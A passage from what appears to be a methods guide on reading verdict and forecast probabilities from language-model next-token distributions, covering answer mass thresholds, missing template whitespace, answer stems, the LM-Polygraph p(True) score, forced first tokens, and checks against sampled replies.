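Warning the model in the prompt helped only sometimes. When the prompt marked where the quoted question began and ended and asked Qwen3-4B not to answer it, the mass was still below 0.5 on 43 of 64 questions. Adding a sentence explaining that the letter instruction was for the readers left the median below 0.5 on all eight models tested, and a second sentence restating the forecasting task raised it above 0.5 on three of them. Two complete prompts written by a language model that had not been told about the failure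 worked better. With either one, letters did not lead on most questions for any model. The failure depends on how the prompt is written, so rewriting the prompt is one way to fix it.

### Missing spaces at the end of the prompt

The chat templates for Mistral and Falcon also had a fault. They end without the space or newline that should come before a reply, so the models often predicted that character first. On Mistral, the most probable token was a bare space on 30 of the 64 questions and a letter on another 30. On Falcon, it was a space on 35 and a newline on 29.

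Adding one space to the end of the prompt made a digit the most probable next token for 63 of Mistral's 64 questions, and one of the five numbers the most probable for 63 of Falcon's. Letters almost disappeared from Mistral's predictions, even with the quoted instruction still in place. Deleting the instruction without adding the space also removed nearly all the letters, but spaces replaced them and the answer mass stayed near zero. A researcher who had tried only the deletion could have wrongly concluded that the instruction was unrelated to the problem.

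The same omission affects published prompts. Guo and colleagues measured the total probability that each model, acting as the judge, gave to AlpacaEval 2.0's verdict tokens. It was at least 0.94 for four of the five models whose templates end in whitespace, but about 0.00001 for Mistral and 0.0007 for Falcon. Counting the verdict tokens with a leading space raised the total to 0.994 for Mistral but only to 0.025 for Falcon, so a missing space does not fully explain Falcon's low total.

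### What an answer stem does

The model processes an answer stem as if it had written those words itself, so the most likely continuation is the missing answer. The stem must continue the message that is already open, because a second opening marker would start a new message.

In the forecast task, the stem raised the median mass above 0.5 on all nine models. On five of them, the prompt ended in whitespace with or without the stem, so the stem did more than supply a missing space.

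A higher mass shows that the numbers are now likely at the position. Whether they are good forecasts is a separate matter, which Guo and colleagues tested on 240 passages. Each model wrote its own notes, answered the questions from them and forecast whether its own answer would be right. They turned the five probabilities into one forecast by taking a weighted average,

$$\hat p=\frac{\sum_{o}(o/100)\,P(o)}{\sum_{o}P(o)},$$

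where $o$ runs over 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and $P(o)$ is the probability of the complete number. The division renormalises, so $\hat p$ looks like a proper forecast at any mass.

Without the stem, the AUROC averaged over three Qwen3 models was 0.4929 (95% interval 0.439 to 0.546), so the forecasts ranked right answers above wrong ones no better than chance. With the stem, it rose to 0.6152. The gain of 0.122 is unlikely to be noise, since its interval runs from 0.045 to 0.199. For Qwen3-14B alone, however, the interval includes zero. On Llama-3-8B, the AUROC rose from 0.523 to 0.604.

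Even with the stem, the forecasts were poor as probabilities. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, and lower is better. Adding the stem lowered it from 0.4749 to 0.2544 for the Qwen3 models and from 0.2640 to 0.2522 for Llama-3-8B. Forecasting 0.5 every time scores 0.2500, slightly better than either model's score with the stem. The Qwen3 score was so bad without the stem because the original readout gave 10 the highest probability on most passages, while the readers were right about two times in three.

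*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim and colleagues, 2026), as Guo and colleagues describe it, distinguishes a model that fails to start answering from one that starts answering but chooses the wrong candidate. A stem can fix the first failure. Once that is fixed, an AUROC of 0.615 and a Brier score above 0.25 indicate the second, which changing the position being read will not fix.

### How a stem can mislead

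With a stem, the reading is the probability of yes given that the reply opened with those words, and the model might seldom open that way on its own. Suppose a model refuses a question 60% of the time and answers yes in 80% of its other replies. A stem could produce a reading of 0.80, though only 32% of the model's replies without the stem are yes. Wang and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B refused all 895 questions in MMLU's moral scenarios category. With a stem, a researcher could read an answer to each question, but users would never see those answers.

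For the forecast task, Guo and colleagues let the four models reply freely to the original prompt and took the first permitted number in the text. Those numbers had an average AUROC of 0.536, compared with 0.613 for the stem readings. Qwen3-14B wrote 70 for 232 of the 240 passages. The stem readings ranked the passages better, but they would have been a poor predictor of the number a user would see.

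Deleting the quoted instruction is another way to put the numbers first, and it also raised the median mass to nearly 1 on the Qwen3 models. But its forecasts ranked the answers less well than the stem's did, by 0.049 on the four-model average. Two prompts can therefore both pass a check on mass and still give different forecasts, because each gives the model different text.

The wording of the stem may also push the answer one way. "The problem with this claim is" presupposes a fault, and even a neutral stem might favour yes. Replacing the long stem with "Number:" changed the average AUROC by only 0.001 on the Qwen3 models, which is reassuring about the ranking but much weaker evidence about the verdicts. A stem that added 1 to the log-odds of every question would leave AUROC unchanged, but it would switch every verdict with log-odds between −1 and 0 from no to yes. Researchers who use a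 stem for yes/no verdicts should try at least two and count how many verdicts change. A stem also prevents the model from reasoning before it answers.

### How much answer mass is enough

Answer mass has no natural cut-off, but we can calculate the range of outcomes that different values allow. Suppose that replies opening with yes or no keep to that verdict, and that all other replies could go either way. The share of sampled replies that end up saying yes then lies between $P_{\text{yes}}$ and $P_{\text{yes}}+1-M$. For a renormalised probability of 0.75, the limits are as follows.

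| Answer mass | Lowest share of yes | Highest share of yes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 22.5% | 92.5% |
| 0.5 | 37.5% | 87.5% |
| 0.9 | 67.5% | 77.5% |

At a mass of 0.5 or below, no renormalised probability can guarantee that most replies will say yes. At 0.9, anything above 0.56 does.

Greedy decoding is certain to pick a verdict token if $M>k/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the number of verdict tokens. This threshold is 0.67 for two tokens and 0.89 for eight. It holds because the most probable verdict token has probability at least $M/k$, and no other token can have more than $1-M$. Below the threshold, a different token may come first, so the researcher has to check which token is most probable.

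A lenient cut-off such as 0.3 keeps more questions but lets through positions where another token has most of the probability. On the original forecast prompt, SmolLM2's median mass was 0.39, and an answer letter was the most likely token on 46 of 64 questions. On one of the rewritten prompts, the median was lower, at 0.31, but one of the five numbers was the most likely token on 56. A cut-off of 0.3 would accept both medians and a cut-off of 0.5 would reject both, although an answer option was the most likely token more often on the second prompt.

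Guo and colleagues apply a cut-off of 0.5 to the median over questions. This is a reasonable way to flag a problem with a whole prompt, but a median doesn't show the worst cases. With the stem, Mistral's median was 0.99, yet 7 of its 64 questions were below 0.5 and the lowest was 0.002. The cut-off therefore needs to be applied to individual questions as well.

The strictest of the three values, 0.90, comes from *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings* (Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts, 2026). They asked models to choose a number from 0 to 30 in games about shared resources and excluded cases where the valid answers had a total probability below 0.90. Their interface returned only the five most probable tokens, so the total included only valid answers among those five. A model that spread its probability evenly over all the permitted numbers would fail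 this test even if it had no risk of giving an invalid reply, which is why they call the threshold conservative. The same can happen to a lesser extent with yes and no, when several spellings share the probability and some fall outside the top five.

Strict cut-offs are also likely to remove the questions on which the model hedges or refuses, so accuracy on the rest may overstate how well it does overall. Readers can judge the effect if a paper reports how many questions were dropped and the result with them included. Many papers don't report enough for a reader to apply any cut-off. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, for instance, does not report the total probability of HIGH and LOW in its main text.

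A low mass suggests that the answer may not be at the position being read, but the score may still be useful. Some p(True) scores ranked answers well even when the mass was tiny, although the forecasts did not.

### The checks in order

The first two checks need only the forward pass that produced the score, and the others take a little more work. The checks follow the order used by Guo and colleagues, without their test for shared first tokens, which is part of choosing the tokens.

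1. Add up the answer mass on every question. Look at the lowest values as well as the median.
2. Record the most probable token in the whole vocabulary. A space, "Sure" or a stray letter gives a first idea of what has gone wrong.
3. Let the model write on from the same position under greedy decoding, with no restriction on its tokens. This distinguishes the answer "A" from the article "A". The text has to be long enough, because a limit of 16 tokens cut off many of Phi-3-mini's replies before any forecast could appear.
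4. Inspect the last characters of the prompt after the chat template has been applied. If the model is trying to write a space or newline, add it and read again.
5. If the answer still comes later in the reply, try an answer stem or rewrite the prompt.
6. Repeat all the checks on the changed prompt, including the search for the right tokens. On Phi-3-mini the five numbers began with the same token before the stem and with different ones after it. If known answers are available, test the new scores against them too.

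A model can pass the checks on mass and on the most probable token while answering the wrong question. Suppose a prompt contains the question "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?", the proposed answer "No", and a request for a yes/no verdict on whether that answer is correct. If the model answers the quoted question instead, it writes "Yes", which counts as approval of the wrong answer. The answer mass is near 1, the most probable token is a verdict token, and the continuation may be only "Yes".

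Guo and colleagues found a case like this in OpenCompass, a collection of benchmark software. Of its 131 configurations for grading with a language model, 27 quote a question with lettered choices and treat the first "A" or "B" in the judge's reply as the verdict, with "A" meaning correct and "B" meaning incorrect. They ran one of these with Llama-3-8B as the judge and reordered the choices in 500 of the graded examples. The judge returned the wrong verdict 44 times when the right answer to the quoted question had the same letter as that verdict, and once when the right answer was C or D. With the choices in their original order, the software accepted every reply as a valid verdict.

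Swapping the proposed answer exposes the error. In the Canberra example, when the proposed answer changes from "No" to "Yes", a model that is judging the proposal should also change from "No" to "Yes", while a model that is answering the quoted question will write "Yes" both times. Asking the model to reply "correct" or "incorrect" also helps, because those words do not answer the quoted question.

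## When yes and no are improbable first tokens

A researcher can compute the ratio of the probabilities of "True" and "False" even when the model will probably begin its reply with another word, such as "The". Whether that ratio indicates the model's answer depends on the verdicts reached in replies that don't start with either word.

### From the first token to the final answer

Every sampled reply has exactly one first token, so the chance of a final yes splits into one part per token. Let $f(t)$ be the chance that a reply ends in yes once it has opened with token $t$, and let $F$, the final yes rate, be the chance over all replies. The law of total probability gives

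$$F=\sum_t p(t)\,f(t),$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, apply the same formula at every position of a reply, to find the tokens at which its outcome changes. *Token-Level Marginalization for Multi-Label LLM Classifiers* (2025) takes the sum over complete outputs instead of first tokens, and limits the length of each path because nobody could list them all.

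In the running example, "The" has probability 0.90, True 0.03, False 0.01 and everything else 0.06. Suppose that replies opening with True or False keep to that answer, that replies opening with "The" end in True 20% of the time, and that the remaining replies end in True 50% of the time. Then

$$F=0.03\times 1+0.01\times 0+0.90\times 0.20+0.06\times 0.50=0.24.$$

The renormalised verdict probability is 0.75, so a researcher who relied on it would report a fairly confident True for a model that ends up at True in about one reply in four. The next-token distribution doesn't show that replies starting with "The" end at True only 20% of the time. If they did so 80% of the time, the distribution could be the same, but the final rate of True would be 0.78, and 0.75 would look like a good estimate.

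The general relation is short. Let $q$ be the average chance of a final yes over all openings that are not verdict tokens, weighted by their probabilities. Then

$$F=M\,R+(1-M)\,q,$$

so the final yes rate is a weighted average of the renormalised probability $R$ and $q$, and the answer mass $M$ is the weight on $R$. In the example $q$ is about 0.22 and $R$ has a weight of only 4%. Doubling the True probability at the expense of "everything else" would raise $R$ from 0.75 to 0.86 but $F$ only from 0.24 to 0.255, which is a warning to anyone who compares a rare yes between two conditions.

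Using $R$ in place of $F$ gives an error of $(1-M)\,|R-q|$. When $M$ is near 1, the error is small whatever $q$ is. When $M$ is tiny, $R$ is accurate only if it is close to $q$. The two could well be close, because a model that ranks True above False might also tend to write "The statement is correct". But whether $R$ and $q$ are close has to be measured for each model and prompt.

### When the first token settles the verdict

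The ranges given earlier for different answer masses follow from the same formula. If a reply that opens with a verdict token keeps to it, $f(t)$ is 1 for every yes token and 0 for every no token. The other openings add nothing to $F$ if they never end in yes, and their whole probability, $1-M$, if they always do. Therefore

$$P_{\text{yes}}\le F\le 1-P_{\text{no}}.$$

The lower limit is above one half only if $P_{\text{yes}}$ is above one half, and the upper limit is below one half only if $P_{\text{no}}$ is above one half. The first-token distribution therefore settles the majority verdict only when yes or no has more than half of the total probability. If yes and no have 0.45 each, their combined mass is 0.9, but the majority verdict is still unsettled because $F$ could be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.55.

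Some evidence supports the assumption that a model keeps to its opening verdict. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023) reports that GPT-4 opened with Yes or No on 95.67% of the test questions and ChatGPT on 98.40%, and argues that the pressure to stay coherent then commits the model to that answer, even when it is wrong. Those models are old, though, and a model with more training in checking its own work might retract an opening "Yes". Some openings also only look like verdicts, such as the "No" in "No doubt", which begins an agreement.

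A few reversals weaken the bound only slightly. If 5% of the replies that open with yes don't end with that verdict, $P_{\text{yes}}$ has to exceed 0.53 instead of 0.50 to guarantee a majority. A researcher can also check for reversals easily by forcing each verdict token and reading a handful of continuations. *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* (2026), which deals with answers several tokens long, points out that the first token's probability is only an upper limit on the probability of the whole answer, so its method counts that probability only if a check on the following tokens confirms that the model would go on to complete the answer.

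### The p(True) score in LM-Polygraph

The bound concerns what the model will write, but a ratio of improbable tokens might still rank answers by how likely they are to be right. A popular version of p(True) offers a way to test this. In LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.p_true*, the prompt shows a question and a possible answer, asks whether the answer is "(A) True" or "(B) False", and ends with "The possible answer is:". The score is the log probability of "True" as the next token, with its sign reversed because the library reports uncertainty. The estimator does not renormalise. A model that follows the format will begin with a label such as "(A", so "True" is an unlikely first token.

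Guo and colleagues ran this estimator on 500 questions each from MMLU and TriviaQA, using three Qwen3 models that answered without reasoning first. True and False together had a median total probability of at most 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ on MMLU and 5.1 × 10⁻⁸ on TriviaQA. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, had the same problem, with medians of about 10⁻⁶ and 4 × 10⁻⁶.

On TriviaQA the most probable token was nearly always one of the two labels, "(A" or "(B". On MMLU it was usually a bare letter from A to D, and for 129 to 215 questions per model it was C or D, neither of which is a verdict label. The models were answering the quoted exam question, which asked for a letter. When Guo and colleagues replaced the possible answer with a wrong one, the most probable token matched the letter of the correct exam answer on 186, 289 and 233 of the 500 questions for the three models. It matched the letter of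 the wrong answer shown in the prompt on only 39, 105 and 117.

The next table gives the AUROC for whether the model's own answer was correct, averaged over the three models.

| Score | MMLU | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability of True (the library's score) | 0.503 | 0.473 |
| True against False, same position | 0.660 | 0.860 |
| "(A" against "(B", same position | 0.563 | 0.857 |
| "A" against "B" after the stem "The possible answer is (" | 0.632 | 0.868 |

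The library's score was at chance on MMLU and slightly below chance on TriviaQA. Dividing it by the sum of the True and False probabilities, taken at the same position in the same forward pass, made it useful on MMLU and good on TriviaQA. This renormalised score was close to the score read after an answer stem, which was 0.028 lower on MMLU (95% interval for the difference −0.058 to 0.003) and 0.008 higher on TriviaQA (−0.002 to 0.018). On TriviaQA, the renormalised score also beat all fourteen of the library's estimators that need only a single answer, the best of which reached 0.815.

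The reason for the difference is in the arithmetic. Since $P(\text{True})=M\,R$,

$$\ln P(\text{True})=\ln M+\ln R.$$

When the mass is tiny, it can vary between questions by a factor of a hundred or more, and this variation outweighs differences in the ratio $R$. Suppose answer X has a mass of 10⁻¹⁰ with $R=0.9$, and answer Y has a mass of 10⁻⁸ with $R=0.1$. The probability of True is 9 × 10⁻¹¹ for X and 10⁻⁹ for Y, so the library's score ranks Y above X even though False is nine times as probable as True for Y.

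On Qwen3-4B, the mass was related to correctness, so its variation did more than add noise. Correct MMLU answers tended to have a smaller mass. The mass alone had an AUROC of 0.353 and $R$ alone had 0.674, while the library's score, which combines the two, had 0.423. The leading letter was more probable on correct answers, which may explain the smaller mass, since it left less probability for every other token. On TriviaQA, the same model's library score had an AUROC of 0.185, so it ranked right answers below wrong ones most of the time.

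The direction varies by model. For Llama-3-8B on MMLU, a larger mass went with correct answers (0.617), and the library's score beat the renormalised one, 0.659 to 0.618. On TriviaQA, renormalising raised the same model's AUROC from 0.664 to 0.832. Renormalising is a sensible default, but it discards the mass, which is sometimes informative.

These results show that a ratio can rank answers well even when its tokens have almost no probability, but not that it usually will. In the forecasting task, renormalising over the five numbers left the ranking at chance, and in the POPE audit, comparing two tokens the model never generated misread most of its "No" answers. In the p(True) experiment, on MMLU with Qwen3-14B, True against False had an AUROC of 0.715, while "(A" against "(B" had 0.502, which is about chance. Both ratios came from the same distributions, and both pairs had a median mass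 below one billionth. Any of the cut-offs discussed earlier, from 0.3 to 0.9, would have rejected both pairs if applied to these medians.

Guo and colleagues compared the p(True) ratio with correctness, but did not check whether it matched the verdict the model would eventually have written. The AUROC also doesn't show that 0.5 is the right threshold between yes and no, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

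### Forcing improbable openings

The direct way to measure $f(t)$ in the total-probability formula is to put token $t$ at the start of the reply and let the model finish. Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, did this for first tokens down to the twentieth most probable, mostly on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They wanted to vary the practice attempts a model learns from in training. The table compares the most probable first token with the twentieth on four instruction-tuned models.

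| Model | Probability, rank 1 | Probability, rank 20 | Correct, rank 1 | Correct, rank 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.653 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.773 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 92.5% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.974 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 96.4% | 90.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.995 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 96.7% | 96.6% |

In nine pairings of an instruction-tuned model with a problem set, the most probable opening was between about a thousand and ten million times as probable as the twentieth, but accuracy differed by at most 6.3 percentage points between them. In the base version of Gemma 4, accuracy fell from 70.0% to 55.3% between the same two ranks, so later training may partly explain the smaller differences in the instruction-tuned models.

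For these replies, the probability of an opening was a poor guide to how the reply would end. But the openings were words such as "First", "Let" and "Convert" at the start of a worked solution. They don't commit the model to an answer, and it can still reach the same result by another route in the reasoning that follows. "Yes" and "No" state the answer outright, so the experiment's results can't be applied to them. The experiment does suggest that a researcher shouldn't guess $f(t)$ from $p(t)$. Equal averages may also hide differences on single problems, and Kim and No found that forcing a variety of openings produced more varied continuations.

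An opening that contains part of the answer has a much larger effect. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) forced models to begin their answers to factual questions with the first token of the correct answer. In each of 16 models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions whose answers had more than one token. It corrected about two thirds of the errors when the model had ranked the forced token second to fifth, and under a third when the token had ranked below the top thousand. Forcing a random token instead lowered accuracy. In checks on Llama 3.1, forcing a plausible but wrong token also lowered it.

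Sok and colleagues left one-token answers out of their main results because the forced token is then the entire answer. Yes and no are one-token answers. If a researcher forces "Yes" and the reply ends in yes, the result shows that the model kept the word it was given, which is no evidence that it would have produced that word unforced. The informative experiments force "The", "Based" or whatever else the model tends to write first.

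The yes/no ratio can also become a better guide as the reply goes on. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B say whether the sum of four numbers was even, in a five-line reply that ended with the verdict. At each position before the verdict, they computed the log-odds of yes against no, using complete answer phrases suited to the prompt. They counted the log-odds as settled once they were at least 2 in the direction of the eventual answer and did not change sign afterwards.

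In the three versions of this task, the log-odds settled an average of 17 to 20 tokens before the verdict appeared. The verdict came 41 to 54 tokens into the reply, so settling took roughly the first 24 to 34 tokens, and a reading at the first token would usually have been too early. In another task, which asked whether one sum was larger than another, settling took only about five tokens. The settled log-odds matched the model's written answer even in the 16% of comparisons it got wrong. These results cover only one model and a narrow range of tasks, but they are a reason not to assume that log-odds read before any calculation will match the answer written after it.

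### Deciding whether to use the ratio

Greedy decoding produces only one reply, so the researcher can let the model write it. For sampled replies, the following procedure estimates the final yes rate and then checks the ratio against it.

1. List the most probable first tokens, using the temperature and sampling settings that matter for the application.
2. Force each common opening by appending its token ID to the token IDs of the prompt. Appending text instead could change how the end of the prompt is tokenized. Kim and No report that standard generation software needs no modification for this.
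3. Sample a batch of completions for each opening and let them run to the end. A tight length limit would cut some openings short more than others, since *Beyond the Opening* (2026) associates "Okay" and "Alright" with longer reasoning than "To" and "First".
4. Record each completion as yes, no or neither, and take the share of yes as the estimate of $f(t)$. Refusals belong under neither, so a low yes rate doesn't by itself mean that most replies say no.
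5. Multiply each share by the probability of its opening and add up the results. The openings left out can add anything from zero to their total probability.
6. Do this for a sample of questions, perhaps 100, and compare the final yes rates with the renormalised probabilities. Count the questions on which the two fall on different sides of 0.5, and check whether they put the questions in a similar order.
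7. If the purpose is to predict correctness, compute the AUROC on questions with known answers as well, for $R$, for $P_{\text{yes}}$ and for $M$ separately. Include a reading after an answer stem. Choose among the scores on one set of questions and report the result on another.

In the running example, suppose 20 of 100 completions after "The" end in True. Adding the probability of the True tokens gives 0.03 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.21, with a standard error of 0.036 from sampling. The omitted openings have a total probability of 0.06, so the estimate lies between 0.21 and 0.27. This whole range is well below one half, so most replies do not end in True, and there is no need to force the rarer openings.

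Bigelow and colleagues use a similar procedure with GPT-3.5, with a second model extracting the final answers, but they weight each completion by its probability. A plain average is better for randomly sampled completions, because likely ones already appear more often. When one opening has nearly all the probability, forcing it is almost the same as sampling whole replies, so the procedure saves little. It is most useful when several openings are common and lead to different verdicts.

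Testing the score against correctness takes a fair number of questions. With 500 MMLU questions, Guo and colleagues' 95% intervals for a single model's AUROC were about ±0.06, so a sample of 100 could not distinguish a weak score from a useless one. The test also has to be repeated for each model and prompt, since the same library score had an AUROC of 0.185 on one Qwen3 model and 0.839 on another.

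Many commercial interfaces return only the few most probable tokens, so a researcher using one may not be able to compute the ratio. AlpacaEval 2.0 reads the top five, and with its prompt the verdict tokens were missing from those five on all 64 questions for both Mistral and Falcon. The researcher can still force the common openings if the interface lets users begin the model's reply.

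## Checking token probabilities against repeated samples

A researcher can sample replies and calculate the share that open with each token, which should match the token's softmax probability apart from sampling error. The share that end in each verdict may differ from these probabilities, because many replies give their verdict only after opening with another word.

In the running example, the first token is True with probability 0.03, and 24% of replies end in True. Out of 200 sampled replies, about 6 should therefore start with True (standard deviation 2.4) and about 48 should end in True (standard deviation 6.0). Using the renormalised probability of 0.75 to forecast the final answers would give 150 replies ending in True.

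If 30 of the 200 replies opened with True, the software that wrote them was almost certainly not drawing from the distribution the researcher read. A setting or the prompt probably differs, and the researcher should find the difference before using either set of numbers. If 6 replies opened with True and 48 ended in True, the setup is working, but the renormalised probability is a poor forecast of this model's replies to this prompt, because it predicted that 150 would end in True.

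It makes sense to check the opening tokens before the final answers, because if the openings don't match, a gap in the final answers could come from the settings as easily as from the model. The gap could also come from the program that extracts the verdicts. A program that searches for the word "true" would count "It is not true" as a yes. Reading about 20 replies by hand can catch such errors.

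### Sampling error

If a token has probability $p$ and the researcher draws $n$ independent samples, the number that open with it has mean $np$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{np(1-p)}$. Dividing by $n$ gives the standard error of the observed share:

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

When 6 True openings are expected in 200 samples, the count will fall between 2 and 11 about 97% of the time. The matching range for final answers is roughly 36 to 60. A sample of 200 can therefore reveal a large error in a rare token's probability, but it can't distinguish 0.03 from 0.02 or 0.05.

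The most familiar 95% interval, the observed share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, breaks down for rare events. If no reply opens with True, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0 to 0. The Wilson interval avoids this. For an observed share $\hat p$ and $z=1.96$, its limits are

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

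For 6 yes replies out of 200, the interval runs from 1.4% to 6.4%. For 0 out of 100, it runs from 0 to 3.7%, so seeing no yes in 100 replies is still compatible with a yes probability of 0.03. At that probability, the chance of seeing no yes in 100 samples is $0.97^{100}$, or 4.8%. A quick rule gives nearly the same answer. If an event never occurs in $n$ samples, the 95% upper limit on its probability is approximately $3/n$.

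Comparing two conditions can take far more samples. Suppose the researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two probabilities, $p_1$ and $p_2$, with a two-sided test at the 5% level. Each condition then needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

samples. A rise from 24% to 34% takes about 320 per condition, but a rise from 0.2% to 0.3% takes about 39,000. At 50 tokens a reply, the two conditions together would take 3.9 million decoding steps. If the question is only about first tokens, two forward passes answer it.

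A researcher with many questions needs only one sample per question, because the total number of True openings should be close to the sum of the True probabilities, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}$. For 5,000 questions with an average True probability of 0.03, the expected total is 150 with a standard deviation of at most about 12, so a count of 110 would be a clear sign that something is wrong. Errors in opposite directions can cancel in the total, so it also helps to group the questions by predicted probability and compare the count with the sum of probabilities in each group. Testing every question separately is less useful, because about 5 in 100 will fall outside their 95% ranges even when nothing is wrong.

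All these formulas assume independent samples. If a program uses the same random seed for every request, it may return one reply 200 times.

Answers listed in a single reply are not independent samples. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *D-Models and E-Models*, asked eight models to write lists of hundreds of digits with stated frequencies, such as 70% twos and 10% each of ones, threes and fours. Some models, including Qwen 2.5, typically put more than 90% of their probability on a single digit at each step. The favoured digit changed from step to step, so the list as a whole was far more varied than the distribution at any one step.

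Averaged over a whole list, the token probabilities matched the digit frequencies, with an average gap per digit of between 0.003 and 0.040 across the eight models and two sets of target frequencies. This agreement is nearly guaranteed, because the software drew each digit from the distribution at that step. The agreement is therefore not evidence that the distribution at a single step matches the frequencies in the list.

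### Why first tokens may not match their probabilities

The sampler, the software that picks each token, often changes the distribution before drawing from it. The table shows how some common settings would change the probabilities in the running example if the researcher had read them at temperature 1 with no other settings applied. The table assumes that True and False are one token each, that True is the second most probable token, and that the remaining 0.06 is spread over many tokens.

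| Sampler setting | Expected True openings in 200 | True to False |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no other changes | 6 | 3 to 1 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.2 | 9 to 1 |
| Top-k with k = 2 | 6.5 | False never appears |
| Top-p at 0.9 | 0 | neither appears |
| Penalty of 1 on the logit of True | 2.3 | 1.1 to 1 |

Sampling at temperature $T$ raises the ratio between any two tokens' probabilities to the power $1/T$, so a temperature of 0.5 turns 3 to 1 into 9 to 1. This lower temperature also moves probability towards the most likely token, which here is neither True nor False. True therefore almost disappears from the samples, even though its ratio to False has grown.

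Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens. Like top-p sampling, it leaves the ratios among the remaining tokens unchanged. If common tokens appear in the expected proportions but rare ones never appear, truncation is the likely cause.

Penalties lower the logits of tokens already in the text, to discourage repetition. Programs differ on whether they count the prompt as part of that text. If they do, the instruction "Answer True or False" can lower both verdict tokens. If both logits fall by the same amount, the renormalised probability stays the same and only the answer mass falls. In the instruction "Reply with True/False", however, True follows a space and False follows a slash, so the prompt may contain the token for True with a leading space and the token for False without one. A penalty could then lower only one of the two tokens the model would answer with. In the table's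 example, this lowers the renormalised probability from 0.75 to 0.52.

Software may report the probabilities either before or after it applies these settings. A researcher can find out by requesting the same distribution at temperatures 1 and 0.5 and comparing the gap between the log probabilities of True and False. If the gap doubles, for example from 1.10 to 2.20, the reported probabilities include the temperature. A similar test with top-k shows whether the software still reports the original probabilities of discarded tokens. Sampling at temperature 1 with truncation and penalties switched off is the simplest way to avoid the problem, unless the aim is to predict what users will see under other settings.

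A difference between the two prompts can produce almost any mismatch between the probabilities and the samples. The researcher may have read the probabilities from plain text but sampled through a chat interface that adds the template and perhaps a system message. A missing space at the end of one prompt can have the same effect. If many samples begin with a first token that had almost no probability in the reading, the prompts may differ. Where the software allows it, comparing them as lists of token IDs will show whether they do.

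Token probabilities from later in a reply depend on the text before them. Thelwall and Yang (2025), in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, had GPT-4o-mini score 96,800 journal articles from 1 to 4 stars, five times each. The model usually wrote "Score: " before the number, so they read the probabilities where the number appeared. In one reply, "3" had a probability of 0.0006 as the first token and 0.997 after "Score: ". The 0.997 should be compared only with the share of 3s among replies that open the same way.

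### Probabilities that change between runs

The reported probabilities can change even when the prompt and reply are identical, as Thelwall and Yang found when they repeated the same request for one article.

| Run | Reply | 3 stars | 4 stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Score in bold | 90% | 10% |
| 2 | Plain score | 82% | 18% |
| 3 | Plain score | 92% | 8% |
| 4 | Plain score | 82% | 18% |
| 5 | Plain score | 92% | 8% |

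Rounding accounts for part of this variation. In the reply that Thelwall and Yang print in full, the gap between any two log probabilities at the same position is a multiple of 0.125. Neighbouring numbers between 16 and 32 have that spacing in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, so the service probably stores its logits in bfloat16. Rounding two logits to the nearest step can change their log-odds by up to 0.125. This would move a renormalised probability of 0.75 to anywhere from 0.73 to 0.77, a change too small for a few hundred samples to reveal.

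The difference between 18% and 8% is about 0.9 in log-odds, or seven to eight of those steps, so rounding the final logits can't explain it. Rounding also happens inside the network, and batching affects it. A server that processes several requests together may add the same numbers in a different order depending on how many requests there are. With limited precision, a different order can give a slightly different sum, and the differences pass through every later layer, though they are usually small. The service may also have run the model on different hardware, or run two versions of it under one name. The repeated pairs of values, 82/18 and 92/8, would fit that explanation, but five runs are far too few to tell.

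A single reading from a hosted model is therefore a risky standard for checking samples. In 200 samples, the expected number of four-star scores is 36 based on run 2 and 16 based on run 3. It is better to request the probabilities with every sample and compare a score's average probability with its observed frequency. On the researcher's own hardware, processing one request at a time and computing in 32-bit precision should reduce the variation. Repeating the same forward pass ten times shows how much remains.

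### Interfaces that return only part of the distribution

Open-weight models give a researcher the probability of every possible next token, but commercial interfaces often return probabilities for only the most probable tokens, or none at all. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) ran into these limits when they asked 35 models whether they agreed with 4,407 everyday statements (*A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*). Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues (2025) ran into them too when they asked models to pick the moral of a fable from five options (*MORABLES*). The table gives the number of tokens for which each interface returned probabilities, according to these and two other studies.

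| Model | Tokens returned | Study |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | 20 | Nguyen and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | 20 | Marcuzzo and colleagues |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | Thelwall and Yang |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5 | Gu and colleagues |
| Claude 3, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Mistral-Large | none | Nguyen and colleagues |
| Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash, o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 | none | Marcuzzo and colleagues |

Thelwall and Yang describe five as the maximum, but the two studies that report 20 also used OpenAI, so five was probably not the provider's limit. All these models came out before autumn 2025. Providers can change their limits at any time and set different ones for newer models, so the table is no guide to what a current model returns, which can be checked in the provider's documentation and with a test request.

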